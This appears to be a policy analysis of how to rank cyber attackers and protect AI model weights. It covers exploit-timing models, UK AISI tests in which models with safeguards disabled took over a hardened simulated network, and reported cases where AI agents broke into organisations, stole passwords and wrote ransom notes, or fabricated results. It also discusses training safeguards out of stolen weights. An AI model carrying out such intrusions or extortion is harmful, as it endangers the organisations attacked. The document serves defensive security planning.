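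The operators also had detailed instructions about when to stop, for example if they found certain security software or if anything unexpected happened. A failed attack by a state may therefore reflect caution rather than a lack of ability.

Rob Joyce, who led the NSA's hacking unit, made a similar point in a talk in January 2016. The Register (2016) quotes him saying that states' use of zero-days is "not that common", because persistence is enough to get into most big corporate networks. Fortune (2016) reports that he thought waiting for a common flaw that the victim had not patched was easier and less risky. An intelligence agency has a motive to play down its secret tools, but data on other states' attacks broadly support his claim.

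### How common simple tools are

*Nation States, Cyberconflict and the Web of Profit* (McGuire, 2021), a study for the computer maker HP, analysed about 200 incidents linked to states. About half of the attacks in a sample from 2010 to 2020 used cheap, simple tools that were easy to buy on criminal markets. About 20 percent used more sophisticated custom-made tools, and the other 30 percent used tools of uncertain origin. Simple tools could therefore make up anywhere from about 50 to 80 percent of the sample.

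Academic studies have found similar patterns. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) covers 350 campaigns by 86 groups of the kind usually linked to states, and finds that most of the campaigns used publicly known flaws. *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023) reports that more than half of such campaigns exploited no software flaw and relied heavily on deceptive emails. Of the campaigns that did exploit flaws, 77 percent used at least one that was already public.

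These results are a good reason for a developer to install updates quickly. *Software Updates Strategies* estimates that the odds of a break-in would be 4.9 times as high for a company that waited a month to update as for one that updated at once. But the results are weaker evidence about the limits of what states can do, because they include only attacks that someone discovered.

Suppose a state carries out 70 simple operations and 30 advanced ones. If investigators discover 60 percent of the simple operations and 10 percent of the advanced ones, they will see 42 simple and three advanced. They might conclude that 93 percent of the state's operations are simple, when the true figure is 70 percent.

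McGuire notes that researchers know more about Russian and Chinese operations than about American or British ones. Visible attacks may therefore reveal least about some of the most capable agencies.

### When to use a tool and when to keep it

A pupil with one good excuse for missing school has to decide when to use it. If she uses it on an ordinary Tuesday, it may not work on the day of a test she hasn't studied for. But if she waits too long, the school year will end before she uses it.

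Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, give a mathematical model of the same choice for an attacker with a cyber tool. The model has five quantities:

- **Stakes (s):** what the attacker would gain by using the tool now. The attacker knows today's stakes, but knows only how likely different stakes are in future.
- **Stealth (S):** the chance that the tool will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
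- **Persistence (P):** the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker keeps it.
- **Discount (w):** how much a gain next year is worth today. At 0.9, a gain of 10 next year is worth 9 now.
- **Value (V):** what the tool is worth to an attacker who always uses it at the best times.

An attacker who uses the tool now gains s, plus the value of perhaps having it next year, which is wSV. An attacker who keeps it gains nothing now but has a better chance of having it next year, which is worth wPV. Using it is at least as good as keeping it when:

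s + wSV ≥ wPV, or s ≥ wV(P − S)

The right-hand side, wV(P − S), is the expected cost of exposing the tool.

To find V, Axelrod and Iliev suppose that the attacker uses the tool whenever the stakes reach some threshold T. If q is the chance of that happening in a given year and G is the average gain when it does, then:

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

Solving for V gives:

V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

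The attacker chooses the threshold that makes V largest. Suppose a die sets the stakes each year, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.5. The best threshold is 2, so the attacker uses the tool on five rolls out of six, for an average gain of 4 per use, and V = 3.33 / 0.505 = 6.60. The expected loss from exposing the tool is 0.9 × 6.60 × 0.3 = 1.78, so it is worth using on a roll of 2 but not on a roll of 1.

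If the tool is easier to detect, with S = 0.1, its value falls to 4.29 and the loss from exposing it rises to 0.9 × 4.29 × 0.7 = 2.70. The attacker then waits for a roll of at least 3.

The difference is small because the stakes on a die are fairly even. In international affairs, a rare crisis can matter far more than an ordinary year. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by changing the die's payoffs to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32:

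| Payoffs | Stealth | Value of the tool | Cost of exposing it | Attacker uses it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.5 | 6.60 | 1.78 | A roll of 2 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.1 | 4.29 | 2.70 | A roll of 3 |
| 1 to 32, doubling | 0.5 | 22.49 | 6.07 | A roll of 4 |
| 1 to 32, doubling | 0.1 | 16.33 | 10.29 | A roll of 5 |

With the uneven payoffs and an easily detected tool, the attacker waits through four rolls out of six. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by the attacks they see when stakes are low or moderate.

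Criminals have less reason than states to wait before using a tool. Someone who sells stolen card numbers earns about the same every year, and when the stakes are constant, the best policy is to use a tool immediately and for as long as it works. Visible attacks should therefore reveal more about what criminals can do than about what states can. Criminals can still be patient, as Cl0p was when it experimented with the MOVEit flaw for almost two years.

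### How long a tool keeps

Persistence (P) is hard to estimate. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on hundreds of flaws in Chrome and Firefox, of which other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent in three years. This suggests that a secret exploit can stay usable for a long time, with P close to 1.

But a tool can stop working even if nobody discovers the flaw it exploits. According to Schneier (2013), in *How the NSA Attacks Tor/Firefox Users With QUANTUM and FOXACID*, the NSA had an exploit for a component of Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, accidentally fixed the flaw when it removed the component.

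Tools that rely on several flaws may be especially hard to keep usable. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, used four zero-days. If a tool needs four flaws and each has a 90 percent chance of lasting the year, the chance that all four last is 66 percent (0.9⁴). Axelrod and Iliev think this put Stuxnet's makers under pressure to use it soon. More bug-hunting by software makers would also make tools less likely to keep working, so states would use them earlier and defenders would see more of them.

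The model covers only one tool at a time, so it may overstate how reluctant states are to use their tools. The NSA was confident that it could replace its Firefox exploit. A state with ten similar exploits loses little by exposing one, so the state with the largest stock may be the most willing to use one.

There is also little evidence that states behave as the model predicts. Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four cases, but they judged the tools' stealth and persistence after the events, which made it easier to find a good fit. Even so, one case did not fit. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare-earth minerals during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain, and Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved this form of pressure for something more important.

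### A real ranking that is hard to observe

Strong states hold back some of their capability, which in one respect supports ranking attackers on a single scale. A state that can use public tools when they are enough, and rare ones when they are not, has better tools than a criminal group with only public ones, even if both send phishing emails.

A defender can't infer a state's rank from its visible attacks, because the state may be hiding its advanced ones. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state has an advanced arsenal, and then sees it carry out ten independent attacks, all with simple tools. A state without an advanced arsenal would use simple tools in every visible attack. If a state with one would use them in 80 percent of its visible attacks, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 10 percent. But if such a state hides its advanced attacks so well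 that 98 percent of its visible ones are simple, the estimate should fall only to about 45 percent.

A single advanced attack is much more informative, because it shows that the attacker could do at least that much at the time. It doesn't show that the attacker built the tool, since state tools leak and change hands.

If analysts treat every simple attack as a sign of restraint, they can put any state in OC5 and no attack will prove them wrong. They need other evidence, such as budgets. RAND cites an American defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year. At RAND's maximum of $1 billion for an OC5 operation, the American budget would pay for three, while a single operation would cost North Korea more than it allegedly spends in a year. These figures support ranking the United States above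 North Korea, but they don't measure what either country can break into.

### Why experts disagree about the top ranks

The shortage of visible evidence may help explain why RAND's experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They differed relatively little on most ordinary digital attacks, such as stealing passwords, but widely on attacks that few groups carry out or that academics seldom study, including physical break-ins, spying by human agents and attacks through suppliers. They disagreed especially about side-channel attacks and access to large numbers of zero-days.

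Some people think SL3 is enough against every attacker, in which case a developer would waste a lot of money on SL4 and SL5. Others think nothing can seriously hinder OC5, in which case even SL5 would give the developer a false sense of safety.

RAND's compromise between these views is reasonable, but it is still a guess about secret capabilities. Some experts may have known about operations that they couldn't describe to the others. Comparing the answers of government specialists with those of company staff could help show whether secret knowledge explains the disagreement. The experts may instead have disagreed about whether the protection was worth the loss of productivity and collaboration, since the most controversial measures were also those that would reduce both the most.

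RAND thinks its assessments could plausibly be too low. It gives examples of states developing new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them, and the experts couldn't score a kind of attack they had never heard of.

### Are model weights worth a state's best tools?

Model weights could be valuable enough for a state to use an attack tool it has kept secret. A stolen copy keeps working after the developer finds the intruder, so the tool only has to stay secret until the copying is finished. A state that believed AI would decide a military or economic contest might consider the stakes as high as any it faces.

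A state also has reasons to hold back. A model loses value as better ones appear, and a state can obtain some of the model's abilities through distillation. An exploit that could be used to steal the weights might also open an enemy's military networks in a war, so the state may prefer to save it.

The choice also depends on the developer's defences. A state gains nothing from using a rare tool if a simple one would work just as well. Suppose that stealing the weights is worth 6 to a state and that it would lose 2.7 by exposing a rare tool, as in the die example. The state should use the rare tool only if doing so raises its chance of success by at least 45 percentage points (2.7 / 6). The probabilities below are invented.

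| Developer's defences | Simple tool succeeds | Rare tool succeeds | Extra gain from the rare tool | State's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 90% | 1.8 | Simple tool |
| Strong against known attacks | 10% | 60% | 3.0 | Rare tool |
| Also strong against unknown attacks | 10% | 30% | 1.2 | Simple tool |

Stopping known attacks leaves the state's chance of success at 60 percent, because the state switches to its better tool. Stopping them is still worthwhile, because it cuts the chance for a criminal with only the simple tool from 60 to 10 percent. To reduce the state's chance too, the developer needs barriers that work even against a tool nobody has seen, such as a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. With such barriers, the state in this example saves its rare tool for another target and has only a 10 percent chance.

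A developer with weak defences should therefore expect to see only simple attacks, however much a state wants its weights. Seeing no advanced attacks would be more informative at a company that simple tools can't get into, but even there it would be weak evidence that none had happened. Project Sauron, a set of spying tools, was in use for at least five years before security companies exposed it in 2016. If investigators have a 20 percent chance each year of discovering an operation, it has about an even chance of staying hidden for three years (0.8³ = 51 percent).

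The most direct evidence would be finding a rare state hacking tool on an AI developer's network. When a security company exposes such a tool, developers could search several years of their records for it and publish how many of them found it.

The victims of tools that states rarely use could also show how high the stakes have to be before a state uses one. If the five or so targets of the Equation Group's hard-drive tool turned out to include companies with valuable trade secrets, a state would have used one of its best tools for something comparable to weights. If they were all military or diplomatic targets, that would suggest a higher threshold, although five cases from before 2015 could not show how states value AI now.

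An agency's leaked or declassified instructions to its hackers would be better evidence of its current priorities. The NSA's rules for FOXACID tied the exploits operators could use to the target's value, and other agencies may have similar rules. A government that learned where a foreign agency ranked AI developers could tell those developers without revealing how it found out.

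## What cheap AI labour does to tiers defined by people and money

RAND ranks attackers by people, time and money. One advantage of this is that a state can hide its best tools more easily than it can hide thousands of employees. But these resources indicate what an attacker can do only while skilled work costs roughly the same for everyone, and AI is making some of that work much cheaper.

### Inputs and results

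RAND defines its attacker categories by what goes into an operation, such as people and money, and its experts judged what each category could achieve in 2024. Those judgments can become outdated if AI lets attackers do more with the same resources. If one person with $1,000 can now do what used to take a team, that person still fits the definition of OC1, but SL1 may no longer stop OC1.

How AI labour affects the ranking depends on how it adds to what attackers already have. The table compares the combined number of people and AI workers available to an amateur and to an OC4 operation under three invented assumptions.

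| Assumption | OC1 | OC4 | OC4's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 100 | 100 times |
| Every operation gains 50 AI workers | 51 | 150 | 3 times |
| Every person directs ten AI workers | 11 | 1,100 | 100 times |
| Every $100 of budget buys one AI worker | 11 | 100,100 | 9,100 times |

AI could therefore nearly close the gap, leave it unchanged or make it far larger. The number of people still matters if AI workers need constant supervision, but if they need none, the computing budget matters most.

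### A network for $168

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a test directly relevant to RAND's budgets. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes OpenAI models attacking Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. Each model had to work without human help to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held the company's research.

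*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the times and costs, and *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the number of runs.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both successful models stayed within the limits RAND sets for an amateur attacker, which are several days and $1,000. At the median price, an amateur could pay for five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra.

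The conditions made the task easier than a real attack in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with hacking.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to alarms.
- A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing servers.
- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
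- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

The lack of defenders in the test matters most for model weights. An intruder who needs 15 hours to take control may fail if a security team notices after two hours. The models also didn't have to take any data out, so the test is no evidence that they could copy terabytes past a hardware limit.

A thief who copied the weights and trained away the safeguards would have something close to the model AISI tested, and could use it in another theft.

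In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By December, two models could beat a much better-protected network.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 78 percent (0.78¹² ≈ 5 percent). Even at that rate, an amateur who could afford five runs would almost certainly succeed at least once.

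### Three cases of real misuse

Attacks outside the laboratory show what people have done with AI against victims who may defend themselves. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025.

In the first case, a criminal used Anthropic's coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in one month and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. The agent searched for vulnerable systems, broke in, collected passwords and wrote the ransom notes. Jackson and colleagues describe the criminal as having limited technical skills, but Anthropic called the attacker "sophisticated" in its announcement. The case shows that one person can do a team's work with AI, but it is weaker evidence that a beginner can.

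The second case involved a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. If that means three to five, the success rate was 10 to 17 percent. The model sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

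Amazon described a less capable attacker in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). A Russian-speaking person or small group, apparently seeking money, used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attackers relied on weak passwords and on management pages left open to the internet. Amazon saw no use of software flaws in the firewalls.

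Amazon judged that the attackers had limited technical skills. When they met a well-protected network, they usually failed and moved on to an easier one. Amazon did not publish how many firewalls the attackers tried, so outsiders cannot calculate their success rate.

These accounts come from companies that could see only part of the attackers' activity and had a commercial interest in the story. They also leave out attackers who used AI without being noticed.

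### The argument that AI flattens the ranking

An expert assistant helps someone who doesn't know how to break into a network more than someone who does. Jackson and colleagues argue that people can no longer assume that a complex attack comes from a skilled attacker. They cite criminals who sell ransomware without understanding the cryptography in it, and North Koreans who hold engineering jobs at large companies despite minimal coding ability.

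Open-weight models make this argument much stronger, because anyone can run them privately and no developer can withdraw them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On short hacking tasks, the better of the two, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched those released seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

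The open-weight models were also cheap. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly affected the tests of the open models. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far through the network as GLM-5.2, and an amateur who could afford 840 runs of it, at a total of about $1,000, might fail every time.

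Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer open-weight model, suggests that hacking ability is hard to keep out of such models. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), its Chinese developer removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor. Removing the material therefore eliminated about a sixth of the improvement, and users can train the published weights further.

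*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency attributed attackers' lower costs to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

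### The argument that the order survives

The same NCSC warning supports the opposite view. The agency found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the AI tools gave them "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. Three weeks earlier its chief executive, Richard Horne, had said that the danger arose "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

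If that remained true, AI would mostly help weak attackers against weak defences. A developer at SL3 or SL4 would face many more attempts, but not much better ones. But the NCSC was describing attacks it had observed, many of which used cheap open models. In AISI's test, the strongest closed models did original security research and devised new techniques. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, criminals could have similar abilities in the first half of 2027. AISI warns that the past gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

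Developers limit what most people can do with their strongest models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests designed to bypass its hacking safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Anthropic's early restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview went further.

But these restrictions don't match RAND's ranking closely. They may keep a model away from a foreign intelligence agency as well as from a teenager, and the Chinese group in Anthropic's report used a commercial American model. The ranking holds up better if strong states can build their own models, steal other people's or buy more computing power.

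The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that the NCSC thinks China is probably the best-equipped country to carry out such an attack. This suggests that the agency doesn't expect AI to make all attackers equally capable. But this is an expert judgement about attacks on infrastructure, not a measurement of who could steal weights.

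Even the best models have limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing the model on 226 challenges based on real systems. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest group. Human experts, or attackers who can afford many more attempts, might still succeed where the model failed.

How much the extra attempts help depends on the target. Suppose every attacker uses the same model and spends the full budget RAND assigns it on independent runs that cost $168 each.

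| Chance that one run succeeds | OC1: 5 runs | OC3: about 5,950 runs | OC4: about 59,500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 45% | 99.7% |

Money makes an enormous difference against the hard target but none against the easy one, where the ranking disappears. The second row exaggerates the advantage, because a defender would probably notice thousands of attempts, and repetition doesn't help a model that fails for the same reason each time. But the comparison explains how AI could shrink the differences between attackers for badly protected companies while leaving them largely intact for well-protected ones.

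### Attribute by attribute

AI affects some of the attributes in RAND's definitions much more than others.

| Attribute | What AI changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| People | One person can direct the digital work of many | The need for spies, burglars and soldiers |
| Expertise | Beginners can get expert help with code and networks | The need to notice when the model is wrong |
| Time | Some work takes hours instead of weeks | The months or years a recruit needs to gain trust |
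| Money | Digital work costs less | The price of bribes, special equipment and large amounts of computing |
| Infrastructure | Attackers can build and run tools faster | Equipment already in place to intercept communications |
| Existing access | Attackers can find exposed passwords faster | An employee's badge and working login |
| State resources | Very little | Legal cover and power over companies |

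OC4 differs most from OC3 in the lower half of the table. Everyone below OC4 has the lowest score on nine attacks, and at least four of these, including an armed break-in, need someone physically present. AI seems more likely to help with model extraction, another of the nine, which uses a model's answers. AI may therefore bring amateurs and lone professionals closer to criminal syndicates in capability without bringing syndicates level with states.

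The disgruntled employee in OC3 may gain more than anyone, because hacking skill is what this attacker lacks and what AI supplies most cheaply. In the earlier example of a theft that needs both a zero-day and physical access, suppose AI raises the chance of managing the first step from 70 to 90 percent for the criminal team and from 10 to 60 percent for the employee. Their chances of physical access stay at 10 and 50 percent:

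| Attacker | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal team | 7% | 9% |
| Employee | 5% | 30% |

AI helped both, but the team went from slightly ahead to far behind. A developer that responds to better hacking tools only by strengthening its outer defences could miss this change. The developer's own staff may also have easier access to powerful models than most criminals do.

AI could help criminals find their own zero-days and catch up with states, but it also helps software makers find and fix flaws. Horne said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. If the share of secret exploits that last a year fell from 90 to 60 percent, a state with 50 of them would have 30 left after a year instead of 45, and would have to find new ones faster to keep its lead. But a developer that installed updates slowly would face more attackers who could work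 out the flaws from the fixes.

AI does not give anyone a new reason to steal weights. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make the groups faster and more efficient. An extortion gang, for example, may use AI to find more hospitals to target.

### Novices and experts, with and without AI

The two views disagree about how much models would help a human attacker, but AISI measured only what models could do alone. A trial could compare four groups attacking copies of the same well-defended network: novices with and without AI, and experts with and without AI. Researchers would randomly assign access to AI within each skill level, and a security team that didn't know who was attacking would try to stop everyone.

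Suppose these were the success rates:

| Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 25% |
| Experts | 45% | 85% |

People could disagree about whether the experts' advantage has shrunk, because experts have gone from being nine times as likely to succeed to only 3.4 times as likely, while their lead has grown from 40 to 60 percentage points. Either answer would be right, so the researchers should decide in advance which measure counts.

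In this example, RAND's scores would rise from 1 to 2 for the novices and from 3 to 5 for the experts. A company can't safely ignore the novices' smaller rise, because RAND calls for a defence when a score is above 1, and that defence would now belong at a lower security level. The attackers' ranking would stay the same, but the security levels would need revising.

A small trial might not settle even that. If 10 of 40 novices succeeded with AI, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 14 to 40 percent, which includes RAND's 20 percent line. If 75 of 300 succeeded, it would run from about 20.4 to 30.2 percent, entirely above the line. Recruiting 300 people is expensive, but it would probably cost much less than building defences for the wrong attackers.

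The trial should include both an open-weight model and the best restricted one. If novices did equally well with either, restrictions would do little to preserve the ranking of attackers. Some tasks should also start from an ordinary employee's login, and some should require the attackers to copy out a dummy file the size of real weights.

Researchers would have to repeat the trial as models improve. A trial in April 2026, when the best model could only just complete AISI's weakly defended network, would have been out of date by December.

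## How the choice of scale changes what a developer defends

If AI changes what attackers of each rank can do, the effect on a developer depends on how the developer uses the ranking. A ranking can give people common names for their security goals, and it does this nearly as well even if a few attackers don't fit it. If a developer uses the ranking to choose its next protection, those few attackers can lead it to choose the wrong one. If it uses the ranking to support a public claim that a system is safe from a class of attacker, a single attacker who doesn't fit the ranking can make the claim false.

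### Common names for goals

Protecting weights is one of the elements shared by the twelve company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Some companies use RAND's levels to state how much protection they mean. For example, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends minimum levels for the whole industry:

| What the model can do | Recommended level |
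|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ |
| Give enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm | SL2+ |
| Substantially speed up AI development | SL3 |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | SL4 |

SL2+ is Google's own addition to the scale. It builds on SL2 with measures such as background checks and a team that looks for intruders around the clock, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

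Even someone who doubts that real attackers fit on one scale can easily follow the table. But the same level name can stand for different protections. Google adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the detailed measures, so a system that Google places at SL3 may lack controls that RAND lists for SL3.

The levels also depend on more than which attackers a company expects. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks. It still recommends only SL2+, although neither SL2 nor Google's additions to it are meant to stop a state. It thinks defenders could adapt after a theft and that stronger security would slow innovation too much.

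Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has a similar mismatch. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that theft won't help anyone, including teams backed by the strongest states, cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly in line with SL4. SL4 would be one level too low if a leading state made stealing such a model a top priority, because only SL5 is meant for operations of that kind. A common scale at least lets outsiders notice the difference and ask about it.

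### Google's inference about weapons

Google also relies on the ranking when it argues that the people a model would help most with weapons of mass destruction probably lack the resources to pose an OC3-level threat of theft. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* used this argument to justify SL2. The April 2026 version keeps the argument but raises the level to SL2+. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the AI policy group GovAI, welcomes the extra protection, especially against insiders.

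The argument is reasonable for a poorly funded group that tries to steal the weights by itself, but less so if cheap tools or AI labour make the group better at stealing them than you would expect from its budget.

A capable thief who sells or publishes the weights can be a bigger problem than the group that wants to misuse them. Suppose criminal syndicates have a 5 percent chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and one in five would publish or sell them. A group that wants a weapon then has a 1 percent chance of getting the model without hacking anything. If its own chance of stealing the weights is 0.1 percent, it is ten times as likely to get the model through the syndicates, and a ranking based on its own hacking ability leaves out that larger risk.

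The evidence about insiders only partly supports Google's argument. RAND gives attackers below OC3 low scores for bribery, which suggests that a poor group would struggle to buy an employee's help, but an employee who shares the group's beliefs may help without being paid. The insider measures in SL2+ are useful against that employee and against one who works for a syndicate.

The security level for the weights should therefore depend on the most capable thief who might pass them on. Google's argument shows only that some of the likely users would be bad at stealing them.

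### Anthropic's list of attackers

Anthropic instead named the attackers that one of its standards covered. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* divided potential thieves as follows:

| Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies | About ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing that can develop new zero-day attacks |
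| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
| Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

This division doesn't match RAND's ranks, because ASL-3 covered the syndicates in OC3 but excluded the insiders closest to the weights. A reader who saw only "roughly SL3" would not have known about that exclusion.

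Anthropic excluded certain states and state-backed groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm they could do. It excluded the insiders because the weapons scenarios it worried about involved many people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak, which gets around a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely than theft to lead to this. It also thought the few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much.

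One employee can publish the weights for everyone, though, so even a single thief can supply many users. If 50 employees have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of a leak is about 5 percent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Jailbreaks may still be the more likely route, but that alone doesn't make the chance of a leak small.

Attackers can also move between the two columns. A criminal gang is covered, but a researcher it bribes is not. If a state starts backing the gang, the gang may move to the excluded column without anyone at Anthropic knowing. A gang that buys a new zero-day attack from a broker stays in the covered column, even though having such tools helped put other groups in the excluded column.

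The exclusions limited Anthropic's security claims more than the controls it could install. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) describes the controls it planned for ASL-3, including ending permanent high-level access to the weights, requiring a colleague's approval for temporary access, and planting fake weights to catch intruders. All of these would make theft harder for a dishonest researcher, even though the standard did not promise to stop one.

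In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. For future models, it has given up fixed lists of controls, which it found "overly rigid". It now asks what a developer should argue about the risk and which attackers the argument should address. For models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons, developers should argue that theft won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This wording covers partners better because it applies to anyone who ends up with the weights. But the only precautions Anthropic mentions there are against "opportunistic theft", and these may not stop a syndicate that plans to sell the weights.

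### Lists, scenarios and exceptions

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems, such as those in factories and power stations. It lets the operator set a separate security level for each of seven basic requirements, which include controlling who can log in, keeping data confidential and keeping the system available. A chemical plant might choose 4 for availability and 1 for confidentiality, because losing control of a reactor could kill people while a leaked temperature reading would not.

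The operator can also divide the plant into zones with different targets. An AI developer could similarly set different targets for the five settings in which RAND considers how to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public use over the internet, and use on a customer's premises. The developer would need different requirements, however, because the seven in IEC 62443 don't include a separate one for suppliers.

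IEC 62443 defines its security levels by the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation, and combines all four into one number. An operator who sets a separate level for each requirement therefore still has to rank attackers on a single scale each time, but no longer has to assume that an attacker who is strong against one requirement is strong against the rest.

A developer could also define its target as a list of attacks that it must stop. In one attack, a gang might buy a contractor's password and try to copy the weights. In another, a researcher with a working login might try to copy them with tools that a state supplies. A single attack can combine attackers of different ranks, and the developer meets its target only if it stops every attack on the list.

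American nuclear power plants already have a target of this kind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the threats a plant must be able to withstand, including armed assault, vehicle bombs, insiders and cyberattacks. It also stages mock armed attacks at each plant at least once every three years.

The smallest change would be to keep a single level and state the exceptions. RAND's advice to adapt defences to the expected attackers already allows this. An exception that adds protection, as Google's SL2+ does, leaves the original claim intact, but one that removes protection, such as "SL3 except against researchers with access", may exclude the route an attacker would choose.

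### One developer, described in two ways

Suppose a developer's network defences meet level 4 of RAND's requirements, its insider controls meet level 3 and its supplier checks meet level 1. Its position, written as a list, is 4, 3, 1.

Expressed as a single level, the developer is at SL1, because a developer has to meet all the measures of a level to claim it. Both methods lead to the same first purchase, an improvement to the item rated 1, because that rating stands out in the list and also keeps the developer at SL1.

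A developer that averaged the three numbers would get 2.7 and might call itself SL3. It would then start working toward SL4, for which only its insider controls and supplier checks fall short, and it might work on the insider controls because they are closer to meeting that level. RAND's stricter rule prevents this mistake.

The methods can disagree about the second purchase. Suppose one attacker tries each route every year, with these chances of stealing the weights:

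- 5 percent through the network
- 15 percent through an insider, or 5 percent if insider controls rise to level 4
- 40 percent through a supplier, 10 percent if supplier checks rise to level 2, or 4 percent if they rise to level 3

If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in the first year is 52 percent (1 − 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.60). The costs below are invented too.

| Purchase | Cost | List: network, insiders, suppliers | Single level | Chance of theft |
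|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4, 3, 1 | SL1 | 52% |
| Suppliers to level 2 | $1 million | 4, 3, 2 | SL2 | 27% |
| Then insiders to level 4 | $4 million | 4, 4, 2 | SL2 | 19% |
| Or then suppliers to level 3 | $6 million | 4, 3, 3 | SL3 | 22% |

A developer that wants to raise its single level would spend the $6 million on suppliers so that it could announce SL3. The insider controls would cost less and prevent more thefts, but they would leave the developer at SL2, with no new level to announce.

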